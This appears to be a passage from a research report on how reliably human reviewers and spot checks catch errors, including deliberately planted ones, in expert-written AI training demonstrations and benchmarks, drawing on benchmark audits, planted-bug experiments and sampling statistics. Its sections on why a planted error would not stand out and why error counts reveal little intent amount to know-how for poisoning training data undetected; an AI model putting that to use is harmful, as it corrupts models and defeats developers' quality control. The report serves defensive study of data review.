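The rule for counting objections explains part of the gap, since Phan and colleagues got 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when a single reviewer's objection was enough to count. The two teams also accepted different evidence. Phan and colleagues report that one reviewer sometimes produced a decades-old paper, unknown to the others, that confirmed a disputed answer. Some questions drew on a contributor's own experiments, which a search of the literature can't confirm. Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer looking for a perfect answer would object even though the question's author hadn't intended to offer one.

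These are good reasons to let authors reply, but a reply can also get a bad question accepted. The authors had prizes and co-authorship at stake and knew more about their narrow topics than most reviewers did, so a reviewer might drop a valid objection.

A disagreement means that a qualified person rejects the recorded answer, whereas an error means that the answer is wrong. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, reviewers will dispute a share

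e × d + (1 − e) × f

of the answers. Suppose that 10% are wrong and reviewers have a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. They will dispute 9% + 9% = 18%. Now suppose that 25% are wrong and the reviewers find only 60% of them, with a false alarm rate of 4%. They will dispute 15% + 3%, which is also 18%. The rate that Phan and colleagues measured fits both cases, and it can't tell us which is nearer the truth unless someone measures d and f separately.

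The most extensive re-check of the exam left many questions undecided. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, several models that attempted each question eight times, and a final panel of their own. They passed 668 questions unchanged and judged another 1,143, or 46% of the exam, flawed but repairable. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections for the flawed questions. These repairs covered notation and formatting as well as wrong answers, so the 46% is not an error rate either.

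After the corrections, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions that had contained an error in the question or answer. This suggests most of the corrections were right, though the test is not fully independent because the team had also used models to find suspicious questions. Zhai and colleagues could not settle the remaining 689 questions, over a quarter of the exam. Some needed a specialist the team did not have, and the experts could not agree on others. A reviewer of training data with an hour and no colleagues to consult is likely to leave more cases unresolved.

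### Code and mathematics

Programming should be easier to audit, since engineers can run the code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experienced engineers.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had repeatedly failed over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and OpenAI found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the full set was therefore faulty, even though three engineers had already screened each task.

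The software projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own repairs. Such a test can be so narrow that it rejects an equally good repair by someone else, which is a different fault from writing a wrong answer. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those that a model had failed, so the audit would tend to miss tests so loose that they accept bad repairs, because models tend to pass them. A loose test is closer to the problem with demonstrations, where a reviewer approves work that is wrong.

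OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and later audited that set too. It used an automated pipeline to flag likely faults in the 731 public tasks, based on models' attempts and failure records. Frontier models had gone from passing 23.3% of these tasks to passing 80.3% in eight months. An 80.3% pass rate means that no more than about a fifth of the tasks have tests the models cannot pass, but it does not limit how many have tests that are too easy.

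Expert-written problems can contain many errors even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the research institute Epoch AI reported that its update of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That percentage is of the whole set, not just the problems that models had failed.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians had to write out a full solution to each question they contributed, mainly to make them think it through. In several cases this exposed a mistake in the original construction, and the contributor corrected the answer. All the contributors could later read each other's questions and solutions, and their discussions led to more corrections, some of major errors. Demonstrations have an advantage over short test answers because they require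 the expert to write out the working, but that advantage disappears if the expert gets the working from a chatbot.

A single round of correction often misses errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in models' results to choose 50 suspicious questions from each of several test sets. Up to 84% of the 50 had real flaws, and with this guidance an expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. Many answer keys contained the same mistake, treating constant-percentage changes, such as some forms of depreciation, as linear. An asset that starts at $1,000 and loses 10% of its value each year is worth $810 after two years, but a linear calculation gives $800, which is close enough that a hurried reviewer might accept it.

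### Medicine and law

Medicine is harder to audit because experts disagree more. They disagreed more about the biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam than about the exam as a whole, and Phan and colleagues cite other research in which physicians often disagreed about complex health topics. An answer may differ from the official one only because practice differs between countries, as with the exam questions that Recchia and colleagues excluded.

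Audits have more trouble establishing correct answers in law. Humanity's Last Exam includes legal questions, but Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could reproduce a correct answer independently. They classed questions from fields where correctness was hard to establish as undecided, so their work gives no error rate for law. The closest evidence comes from *FindTheFlaws*, in which three attorneys often did not support each other's objections, but this measures disagreement rather than error.

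### Why a planted error would not stand out

Most of the faults in these audits look like honest mistakes. A saboteur has little to gain from a slip in the last line of a calculation about stars, or from leaving out a convention that specialists take for granted. Faults were also common, at rates of at least 13% to 26%, in tests built from ordinary exercises and exams, such as undergraduate physics problems, which nobody has an obvious reason to sabotage. The mathematicians in Leipzig also corrected their mistakes when they saw them.

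The auditors classified faults by what was wrong with the question or answer, so their categories don't show why the writer made the error. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had a financial reason to submit questions that no model could answer, and recording a wrong answer is an easy way to make a question seem unanswerable.

The same error can recur without anyone intending it. The depreciation mistake appears in many answer keys, probably because the writers shared a misconception. Land and Bikel also found errors that dataset makers had copied from older sets, sometimes into many new versions of the same question. An investigator who suspects sabotage from a pattern of errors in training data would first have to rule out these explanations.

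Nobody knows the background rate of honest error in expert demonstrations, and it may well be lower than in tests made to be difficult. If it is only 5%, well below every rate in the physics audit, a batch of 1,000 demonstrations would contain about 50 honest errors. A saboteur who planted five more would bring the total to 55, and a buyer would be unlikely to notice the difference from a spot check. Even an auditor who found all 55 would have to work out which five were deliberate.

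## How well human reviewers find planted errors

Experimenters can measure how many faults ordinary reviewers miss by giving them answers with known faults, often ones the experimenters paid someone to insert. The reviewers don't know about the faults, and the share they find estimates their detection rate. An audit can count faults, but it can't show how many an ordinary reviewer would have missed.

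### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

McAleese and colleagues' test of CriticGPT is the experiment closest to expert data work, because its reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. A contractor took Python code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor then checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found it all three times, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

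One of the published examples is a function that makes a list of n empty lists:

```python
# before
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# after
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

With n = 3, both versions display three empty lists. But the original creates three separate lists, while the altered version creates one list and refers to it three times. If a program then adds 7 to the first list, the original gives [[7], [], []] and the altered version gives [[7], [7], [7]]. A reviewer who runs the function will see nothing wrong in the result unless they change one of the lists.

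Other contractors then reviewed the altered code and wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Contractors scored the critiques by comparing several for the same code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They had a description of the planted bug and judged whether each critique had identified it.

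The human reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. The paper shows the human rate only as a bar on a chart, so there is no exact figure to compare with other studies. The rule for planting bugs was meant to remove those that a critic always caught, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. Training on bugs of this kind helped CriticGPT, but ChatGPT had no such training and still did much better than the reviewers.

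Part of the gap reflects how readily people and models report possible problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and imaginary problems. Human critiques contained many fewer of both than model critiques did. Reviewers who list every suspicion will detect more planted bugs than reviewers who understand the code equally well but report only what they are sure of.

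After reading some of the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues offered three explanations for the result, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments than the models, some contractors lacked knowledge that the task required, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The ranking is the researchers' judgement and was not tested in a further experiment. To catch more bugs, a buyer can ask for longer reviews and try to match reviewers to subjects, but neither helps much with a bug that most specialists would miss.

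The experiment may also make review look easier than it is in some settings. The code samples were short, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that it studied errors a reviewer can point to in one place, while a real mistake may be spread across many parts of an answer.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on real training data, most of which was not code. CriticGPT critiqued a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Whenever a critique described a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the problem was real and serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower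 rating only 6% of the time.

The first figure, 24%, covers only the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged as having a problem. If it had flagged half of the "flawless" answers, 12% of all "flawless" answers would have confirmed problems. If it had flagged a fifth, about 5% would. Neither figure would include problems that CriticGPT missed.

The difference between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much the critiques helped, either. The critic had picked out answers more likely to be faulty, so a second reviewer would probably have rejected more of them even without its comments. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints, since OpenAI says trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the model has invented.

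Even with these reservations, the result shows that answers rated "flawless" can have serious problems, and that agreement between two reviewers is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. A second reviewer may rarely object because the answers are good or because both reviewers missed the same faults, and the 6% figure is consistent with either explanation. But contractors confirmed problems after reading a critique, which makes it harder to believe that the answers were all good.

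### Half an hour with a search engine

The second explanation McAleese and colleagues give is missing knowledge. GPQA, a 2023 test, measured how far a web search can make up for it. The test has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that people outside the field could not simply look up the answers.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly, after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding questions the experts later identified as flawed.

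A person who guessed at random would get 25%. Suppose the non-experts worked out the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed on the rest. Their accuracy would then be

k + (1 − k) / 4,

so an accuracy of 34% means that k is 12%. For the specialists' 65%, k is 53%. The calculation is crude, because people often rule out one or two options before guessing, but it shows how little half an hour of searching gained the non-experts. It also shows that specialists often failed to reach the recorded answer to a question in their own field.

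These figures come from participants who answered the questions themselves, so they are not detection rates. A reviewer starts with somebody else's worked answer, which can make the job easier because checking a step usually takes less work than thinking of it. It can also make the job harder, because a fluent argument for the wrong option may persuade someone who would otherwise have stayed unsure. The deceptive solutions that Recchia and colleagues commissioned for GPQA questions would be good material for testing which effect is stronger, but the team found it too costly and difficult to recruit more specialists for such a test.

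GPQA's questions are also unusually hard, because their writers were trying to stump people who could use search engines. A reviewer with a general scientific education will do better on routine material, but when tasks are chosen to be too hard for current models, even a capable generalist with web access is a poor substitute for a specialist.

### Misleading summaries

Reviewers also miss planted errors when the task needs no specialist training and has no deadline. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to criticise summaries that each answered a question about one aspect of a short story, encyclopedia entry or web article. In some of the summaries, a labeller (someone who writes and judges material for AI training) had planted a flaw that was hard to detect and written down the criticism a good reviewer should make.

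Another labeller, who had not seen the text before, then tried to list everything wrong with the summary. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told labellers to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. Labellers working alone found the intended flaw in 27% of cases. The standard error was five percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between about 17% and 37%.

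The instructions may explain part of this poor result. The texts were up to 3,840 tokens (nearly 3,000 words) long, and labellers were supposed to read only as much as they needed to write their criticisms. In an ordinary example from the same project, a summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom, but the story's last words make clear that its king is a character in the video game Minecraft. A reviewer who stopped reading earlier would have had no reason to doubt the summary.

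Reviewers could also find a real fault other than the planted one. For each misleading summary, unassisted reviewers made an average of 0.62 criticisms that the writer accepted as valid. Some of those would have been enough to send the summary back, so the 27% probably understates how often reviewers would have noticed that something was wrong. It is still the right figure for judging whether a particular planted error would survive, because a writer whose summary is returned for a missing detail can add the detail and leave the planted error in place.

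When labellers could see a model's criticisms, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, and the share of their own criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71%, compared with 73% without help). They could therefore recognise many of the flaws they missed on their own, but needed something to draw their attention to them.

### Errors in medical manuscripts

Scientific journals have studied the problem longer than AI companies have, because they rely on specialists to catch mistakes in other specialists' work. *Keep calm and carry on* describes the largest experiment, in which researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers that had already passed review. They sent the altered papers to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper.

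In a trial of reviewer training, reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and about three of the nine major errors in a paper, or roughly 29% to 33%. They missed the others despite spending an average of nearly two hours on a manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

Some reviewers were probably much better than others at finding errors, so the chance of catching an error depends a good deal on who reviews the manuscript. In the paper with the 2.58 average, the standard deviation of the number of errors found was 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error and finding one had no effect on finding another.

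Peer review differs from data review in ways that affect the comparison. A reviewer who has found two fatal problems may recommend rejection without listing the rest, which lowers the count. A manuscript with nine major errors also gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong. With a 29% chance of catching each one, and again assuming independence, a reviewer would miss all nine only about 5% of the time. At the same rate, a reviewer would miss the only error in a demonstration 71% of the time.

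The BMJ trial also tested training, giving some reviewers a workshop and others a self-teaching package. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that reviewers who used the package found significantly more errors and rejected more papers, while those who attended the workshop didn't improve in the same way. The gain didn't appear to last. An analysis of four trials in *Impact of interventions* found no effect of training on the quality of reviews, but the uncertainty was large. The analysis also combined the two groups from the BMJ trial, which could have hidden a benefit from the self-teaching package.

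### When reviewers do well

Detection rates can be much higher. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia and colleagues asked programmers, lawyers and clinicians to judge answers whose faults other people had already established. The programmers did best, finding 98% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejecting only about 1% of the sound ones. They examined short solutions to competition problems. About half of the solutions contained a bug that GPT-4 had inserted and then failed to notice when asked to check the code.

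One of the programs is supposed to print the heights of the three highest of ten hills. It sorts the heights correctly but skips any hill that is the same height as the one before it. If the highest hills measure 3,000, 3,000 and 2,900 metres, it prints two numbers instead of three. A test with ten different heights would not reveal the bug, but a reviewer who thinks of a tie can expose it at once.

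Several things probably explain why these programmers did so much better than OpenAI's. The competition problems stated exactly what a program should do. The solutions were short and required less knowledge of specialised libraries. The reviewers also had to supply an input on which the program failed if they called it wrong, or four on which it worked if they called it right. Making up test cases forces a reviewer to think about unusual inputs, such as two hills of the same height. The study didn't test these reasons separately.

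Code can still be hard to review, though. McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, and only one solution in each pair passed the tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the one that passed and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder.

An independent attorney found 82% of the flawed sentences in arguments about contract and evidence problems and objected to 4% of the sound ones. But Recchia and colleagues had already removed the disputed sentences, so the figure measures how well a lawyer finds flaws that other lawyers can agree on. Three clinicians voting on sentences about surgery found 90% of the flawed ones and objected to 9% of the sound ones. The surgery test included only 39 flawed sentences, and few buyers pay three doctors to review every answer.

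Clinicians working alone did far worse on complete medical answers. GPT-4 had written the answers in response to difficult exam questions, and the errors were its own. The clinicians recognised 44% of the wrong answers and rejected 8% of the right ones. Faulty answer keys or differences in medical practice could explain some of the missed errors, although the team had already excluded the most doubtful questions.

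The table puts these results together. The time is what reviewers actually took, where the researchers reported it.

| Source | Material | Reviewers | Time | Known faults found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | misleading summaries | labellers | no limit | 27% | not reported |
| *Keep calm and carry on* | medical manuscripts | BMJ reviewers | nearly 2 hours on average | 29% to 33% of major errors | not reported |
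| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT's code with planted bugs | programmers, median 5 years of Python | median about 50 minutes | far fewer than the AI critics found | not reported |
| Recchia and colleagues | complete medical answers | one clinician for each | not reported | 44% | 8% |
| Recchia and colleagues | sentences in legal arguments | one attorney for each | not reported | 82% | 4% |
| Recchia and colleagues | sentences in surgical arguments | majority of three clinicians | not reported | 90% | 9% |
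| Recchia and colleagues | short competition programs | one programmer for each | not reported | 98% | 1% |

Professional training doesn't explain the order of the results, since doctors appear near both ends. The type of task probably matters more. Reviewers do best with short programs they can test and single sentences they have to judge one by one. They do worst with longer texts, where they must first decide where to look. Most demonstrations are more like the longer texts.

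Some reviewers noticed that an answer was faulty without identifying the known fault. Recchia and colleagues used a language model to compare each reviewer's explanation with the recorded one. The attorney called 82% of the flawed legal sentences flawed, but gave a matching explanation for 59%. Explanations matched for 34% of the medical answers that the team could compare. Some mismatches may be differences of wording or mistakes by the model. But a reviewer who objects to the wrong thing may revise a demonstration and leave its actual error in place.

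Faults were hardest to agree on in explanations that were right about whether a program worked but wrong about why. Two programmers read these explanations, and their accounts of the problem matched in only 26% of cases. For most of the explanations, only one of the two noticed a fault at all. A reviewer would have the same difficulty with a demonstration that has a correct final answer but a mistake in the working.

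### Would warnings or better pay help?

In several of these experiments, the reviewers' job was to find faults. Saunders and colleagues asked their reviewers for every possible criticism, and OpenAI's contractors knew that they were writing critiques. Both groups still missed many of the planted errors, which weakens the objection that reviewers might do much better if they knew that errors were there.

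Recchia and colleagues changed their instructions partway through preparing the medical questions. For the first 149 answers, the clinicians reviewing them did not know that the team had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4. For the remaining 170, the team told them that the model got only 20% right. One clinician, who reviewed every question, became more sceptical. This clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other nine clinicians, who shared the questions between them, agreed with the official answers 54% of the time both before and after the warning.

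The team didn't assign the warning at random, so the first clinician may have improved through practice or because the later questions were different. Even after the warning, the others evidently lacked the medical knowledge to tell which answers were wrong.

A more specific warning can help more. Security reviewers often know what type of fault to look for. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to search a web application specifically for vulnerabilities. In a later experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who had missed the vulnerability found it after a warning that it existed, but 60 participants still could not. Nobody can give such a warning in ordinary data review, because nobody knows which demonstrations are faulty or what is wrong with them.

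Making reviewers more accountable had no clear effect in a trial at a medical journal. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), researchers altered an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, some of whom had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied each commented on an average of about two of the paper's weaknesses. Those who signed did no better than those who stayed anonymous, and hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference either.

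None of these experiments varied reviewers' pay, so its effect is unknown. The BMJ reviewers were unpaid and OpenAI's contractors were paid, but their tasks were too different for a comparison to show whether pay matters. Higher pay could well lead to longer reviews, and McAleese and colleagues considered short reviews the main reason their contractors did badly. It would help reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge less. The non-experts who attempted GPQA spent over half an hour on each question and still did only slightly better than chance.

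How a buyer pays reviewers also affects what they report. A bonus for every fault reported would encourage doubtful objections, which would raise the false alarm rate along with the detection rate. A bonus for every fault confirmed avoids this, but somebody has to confirm the faults. An experimenter can do that easily because the planted error is on record. A company checking new demonstrations has no such record and would need a second expert who knows at least as much as the first.

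Everyday reviewers may also be less alert than the people in these studies, who encountered errors often. Nearly three-quarters of the medical answers in the clinicians' test were wrong, as were half of the competition programs. A contractor who has approved 40 sound demonstrations in a row has less reason to suspect the next one, and may be expected to check it in less and less time. But many of the planted errors were unusually hard to find because their writers had tried to hide them. Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of ordinary careless mistakes. The low detection rates are a better estimate of how reviewers would do against a capable expert who set out to deceive them.

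## How much a spot check can detect

A faulty demonstration can survive a spot check in two ways: the buyer may leave it out of the sample, or a reviewer may examine it and miss the fault. Suppose the buyer draws a random fraction f of a batch, and reviewers have a detection rate of s. The check then catches any particular faulty demonstration with probability f × s and misses it with probability 1 − f × s. To find nothing, it has to miss all k of the faulty demonstrations in the batch. If one miss doesn't make another more likely, the chance of finding at least one fault is about

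1 − (1 − f·s)ᵏ.

The formula is approximate because the sample has a fixed size, so each faulty demonstration in it leaves slightly less room for the others. Veterinary scientists use an exact version when they screen animals with a test that misses some infections. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* describes the version developed by Cameron and Baldock and gives the example of a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. For a batch of thousands, the exact and approximate answers are almost the same.

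### One batch of 10,000

A developer buys 10,000 demonstrations, 50 of them faulty, and reviews a random 2%, or 200. On average, the sample will contain one faulty demonstration. Reviewers who never missed a fault would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If they caught only 30% of the faulty demonstrations they reviewed, the chance would fall to about 26% (1 − 0.994⁵⁰). Raising it to 95% at that detection rate would require reviewing about 19% of the demonstrations, or more than 1,900.

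The 0.3 is an assumption. It is close to the share of planted faults that reviewers found in misleading summaries and medical manuscripts, but far below the 98% that programmers achieved on short programs they could test. The detection rate for expert demonstrations could lie anywhere in that range, or below it for the subtlest errors.

| Detection rate | Chance that a 2% sample reveals a fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
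|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 5.8% of the batch |
| 80% | 55% | 7.3% |
| 30% | 26% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 58% |
| 0% | 0% | no sample is large enough |

A spot check can find a fault and still leave most of the others in the batch. Manufacturers measure what remains after inspection as "average outgoing quality", which *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* calculates for inspectors who make mistakes. In the example, reviewers remove an average of 0.3 faulty demonstrations and leave 49.7. Even if they reviewed all 10,000, they would leave about 35. A spot check is therefore useful mainly as evidence to help the developer decide whether to accept the batch, reject it or look further.

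The formula assumes that each fault gives reviewers an independent chance to notice a problem, so it overstates the chance of detection when faults have a common cause. Suppose all 50 faults come from one misconception, like the depreciation mistake in the mathematics answer keys, and there is a 30% chance that the reviewers know enough to recognise it. A 19% sample will almost certainly include several examples, but the chance that anyone objects is still only 30%, and reviewing the whole batch wouldn't raise it. If nobody on the review team can recognise an error, s is zero for that error and the chance of detecting it is zero at any sample size.

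The chance of finding faulty demonstrations also depends on how the developer draws the sample. Suppose 250 contractors wrote 40 demonstrations each, and two of them each wrote 25 of the faulty ones. A developer who picked five contractors at random and reviewed everything they wrote would also examine 200 demonstrations. But the sample would include either of those two contractors only about 4% of the time, so even perfect reviewers would usually find no faulty demonstrations.

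Animals in the same herd create a similar problem for vets, because they tend to be healthy or infected together. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ.

Here b is the number of items sampled from each group, and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. It is zero when they are no more alike than members of different groups. If the developer takes all 40 demonstrations from each chosen contractor and ρ is 0.1, D is 4.9. Reviewing 200 demonstrations then estimates the fault rate about as precisely as reviewing 41 drawn at random from the whole batch.

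### One contractor's work

A spot check gives a developer much less evidence about an individual contractor. If a contractor wrote 40 demonstrations, three of them faulty, a 10% check would cover four. With a detection rate of 0.3, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. With perfect reviewers, it would be about 27%. Reviewing all 40 at a detection rate of 0.3 would give a 66% chance.

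If a spot check finds one of the three faulty demonstrations, and the developer returns it for correction and accepts the rest, the other two go into training. If the developer has the same reviewers examine the remaining 39, they will find both faults only 9% of the time and miss both 49% of the time. The developer could discard all 40, but that would throw away 37 sound demonstrations, and it would not know whether it was removing two more faults or none.

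### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check 300 random demonstrations from a large batch, the chance that they find no faults is (1 − s·p)³⁰⁰, where p is the fraction of demonstrations that are faulty and s is the fraction of faulty demonstrations that reviewers detect. This chance drops below 5% once s·p reaches about 1%. If perfect reviewers find no faults, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the demonstrations are faulty. If reviewers detect only 30% of faulty demonstrations, the same result gives a limit of about 3.3%. In a batch of 10,000, these limits are about 100 and 330 faulty demonstrations.

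The 95% means that a batch with a fault rate above the limit would produce a clean sample this large less than 5% of the time. After n clean checks, the limit is approximately 3/(n·s), where s is the probability that a reviewer catches the error in a faulty demonstration. As s approaches zero, the limit rises until it rules nothing out. If reviewers cannot recognise an error, 300 clean checks are compatible with a batch in which every demonstration contains it.

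Epidemiologists reach the same conclusion about disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty that a population is free of an infection would require testing every individual with a perfect test. No test is perfect, so officials have to settle for a stated level of confidence, which they can calculate only if they know how often their test misses a case.

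### How misses distort the measured error rate

Dataset makers seldom do this kind of calculation. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers that reported an error rate, the median number of items inspected was 200, and none gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Round numbers such as 100 and 200 were common.

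Small samples give imprecise estimates. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculate that if 5% of a batch of 1,000 items are wrong, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A sample of 200 reduces it to 2.75 points. But their formulas have no term for faults that the inspector misses. If the true rate is 5% and the inspector catches 30% of faults (s = 0.3), the measured rate will average 1.5%, and a larger sample will only narrow the margin of error around that figure.

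This may have happened with TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relationship between the people or organisations they mention. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong. Researchers who later inspected the whole dataset put the figure at 23.9%. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap, although *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* presents the case as a reason to inspect more items. At a true rate of 23.9%, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the makers found around 20. If both teams judged errors by the same standard, the makers detected about 28% of them, which is close to 0.3. This is only a rough indication, because the second team may simply have been stricter.

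When reviewers miss errors, a formal rule for accepting or rejecting a batch can also fail. These rules come from acceptance sampling, which the American military first used to check equipment on delivery. The buyer chooses an acceptable fault rate and an unacceptable one, then picks a sample size and a maximum number of faults that will usually distinguish batches at the two rates. Klie and colleagues propose the method for annotated data because it can require up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate, especially if the buyer examines items one at a time and stops once the result is clear.

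In one of their examples, a fault rate of 2% is acceptable and 5% is not. A rule that meets their requirements for a large batch is to check 230 items and reject the batch if more than eight are faulty. With perfect reviewers, a batch with 2% faults passes about 95% of the time and a batch with 5% faults only about 18% of the time. If reviewers catch 30% of faults, the 5% batch will appear to have a fault rate of 1.5% and will pass 99% of the time. Industrial engineers have long known that such rules depend on the inspector's accuracy. In 1975, Hoag, Foote and Mount-Campbell included inspector error in two common types of sampling plan.

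### False alarms

The demonstrations that reviewers flag include both real faults and false alarms, like the exam answers that experts disputed. Suppose 1% of 10,000 demonstrations are faulty, s is 0.3 and the false alarm rate is 5%. If reviewers examine them all, they will flag 30 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 6% of the flagged demonstrations will be faulty. In a spot check of 200, the developer would get about ten flags, and on average fewer than one would be correct. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* applies the same calculation to people who test positive for an infection.

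Sending the flagged demonstrations to a better-qualified expert can clear up the false alarms, but it cannot catch the 70 faults that the first reviewers missed, because those were not flagged. The expert has to examine only ten demonstrations instead of 200. *Effects of False and Incomplete Identification of Defective Items* analyses two-stage sampling with both kinds of mistake and describes how to account for the cost of a better inspection when the first is inconclusive.

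Without a second stage, false alarms would make a clean sample almost impossible to obtain. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance that 300 perfect demonstrations would all pass is about one in five million. A buyer can tolerate some flags, but then needs many more checks. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives figures for tapeworm infection, using a test with a false alarm rate of 4%. With a sample of 100 and at most one positive allowed, a region with no infection would pass only 8.7% of the time. A sample of 7,500, with up to 325 positives allowed, would raise that to 93%.

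### Why a count of errors says little about intent

A company might hope to catch a saboteur by looking for contractors with unusually many errors. How well this works depends on how many errors honest contractors make. Suppose they make one in 15% of their demonstrations. This is about the rate at which experts disputed answers in the audit by Phan and colleagues, although a disputed answer need not be wrong and their questions were exceptionally hard. A set of 40 demonstrations would then contain six honest errors on average, with a standard deviation of

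√(40 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 2.3.

Two planted errors would bring a typical total to eight, less than one standard deviation above the average. About 24% of honest contractors, or roughly 60 in a workforce of 250, would have at least eight errors by chance. If the company investigated only those with 12 or more, it would still expect to investigate about three honest contractors and would very probably miss the saboteur.

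A contractor who planted two errors is about 1.6 times as likely to have a total of eight errors as one who planted none. If the company knew that one of its 250 contractors had planted two errors, finding eight in someone's work would raise the probability that this person was responsible from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 157, which is too low to fairly dismiss them.

These figures assume that the company finds every error. Reviewers with a detection rate of 0.3 would find an average of 1.8 errors in the honest contractor's work and 2.4 in the other's. Chance alone would make the totals vary by more than one error from contractor to contractor.

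In a cleaner batch, a few errors would stand out more. If honest contractors made errors in only 0.5% of demonstrations, about one in 900 would have three or more errors in 40 demonstrations. Three confirmed errors would then be a good reason to look at a contractor's other work, though not proof of intent. But at a detection rate of 0.3, reviewers who checked all 40 demonstrations would find all three errors less than 3% of the time.

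### Choosing what to review

A developer can improve its chances of finding errors, without doing more reviews, by checking the demonstrations that are more likely to be faulty. Some dataset makers discard items completed in improbably short times, and a developer could use the same signal to choose which items to check. Phan and colleagues looked for problems in submissions from authors with low acceptance rates. McAleese and colleagues tried using automatic scores for the AI critic's comments to choose which ChatGPT answers people should review. People who started with the highest-scoring critiques were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones.

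Suppose a screen picks out 1,000 demonstrations from the earlier batch with 50 faults, and 20 of the faults are in this group. If the developer spends all 200 reviews on the group, it samples a fifth of it, and with s at 0.3 the chance of finding a fault is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%, compared with 26% for a random sample of the same size from the whole batch. If the screen were useless and the group contained only five faults, the chance would be 27%, no worse than with the random sample.

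However, a developer that reviews only items that look suspicious would no longer know the fault rate of the whole batch, because Klie and colleagues warn that such items give a biased estimate. Researchers who examined a smaller, unrepresentative sample of TACRED put its error rate at around 50%, about twice the figure from the full inspection. A developer can avoid this problem by setting aside some of its reviews for a random sample and using only that sample to estimate the rate.

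Risk scores also miss the errors that reviewers miss. A contractor may have a clean record because the work is good or because reviewers could not see its errors. Either way, the developer will check that contractor's demonstrations less often.

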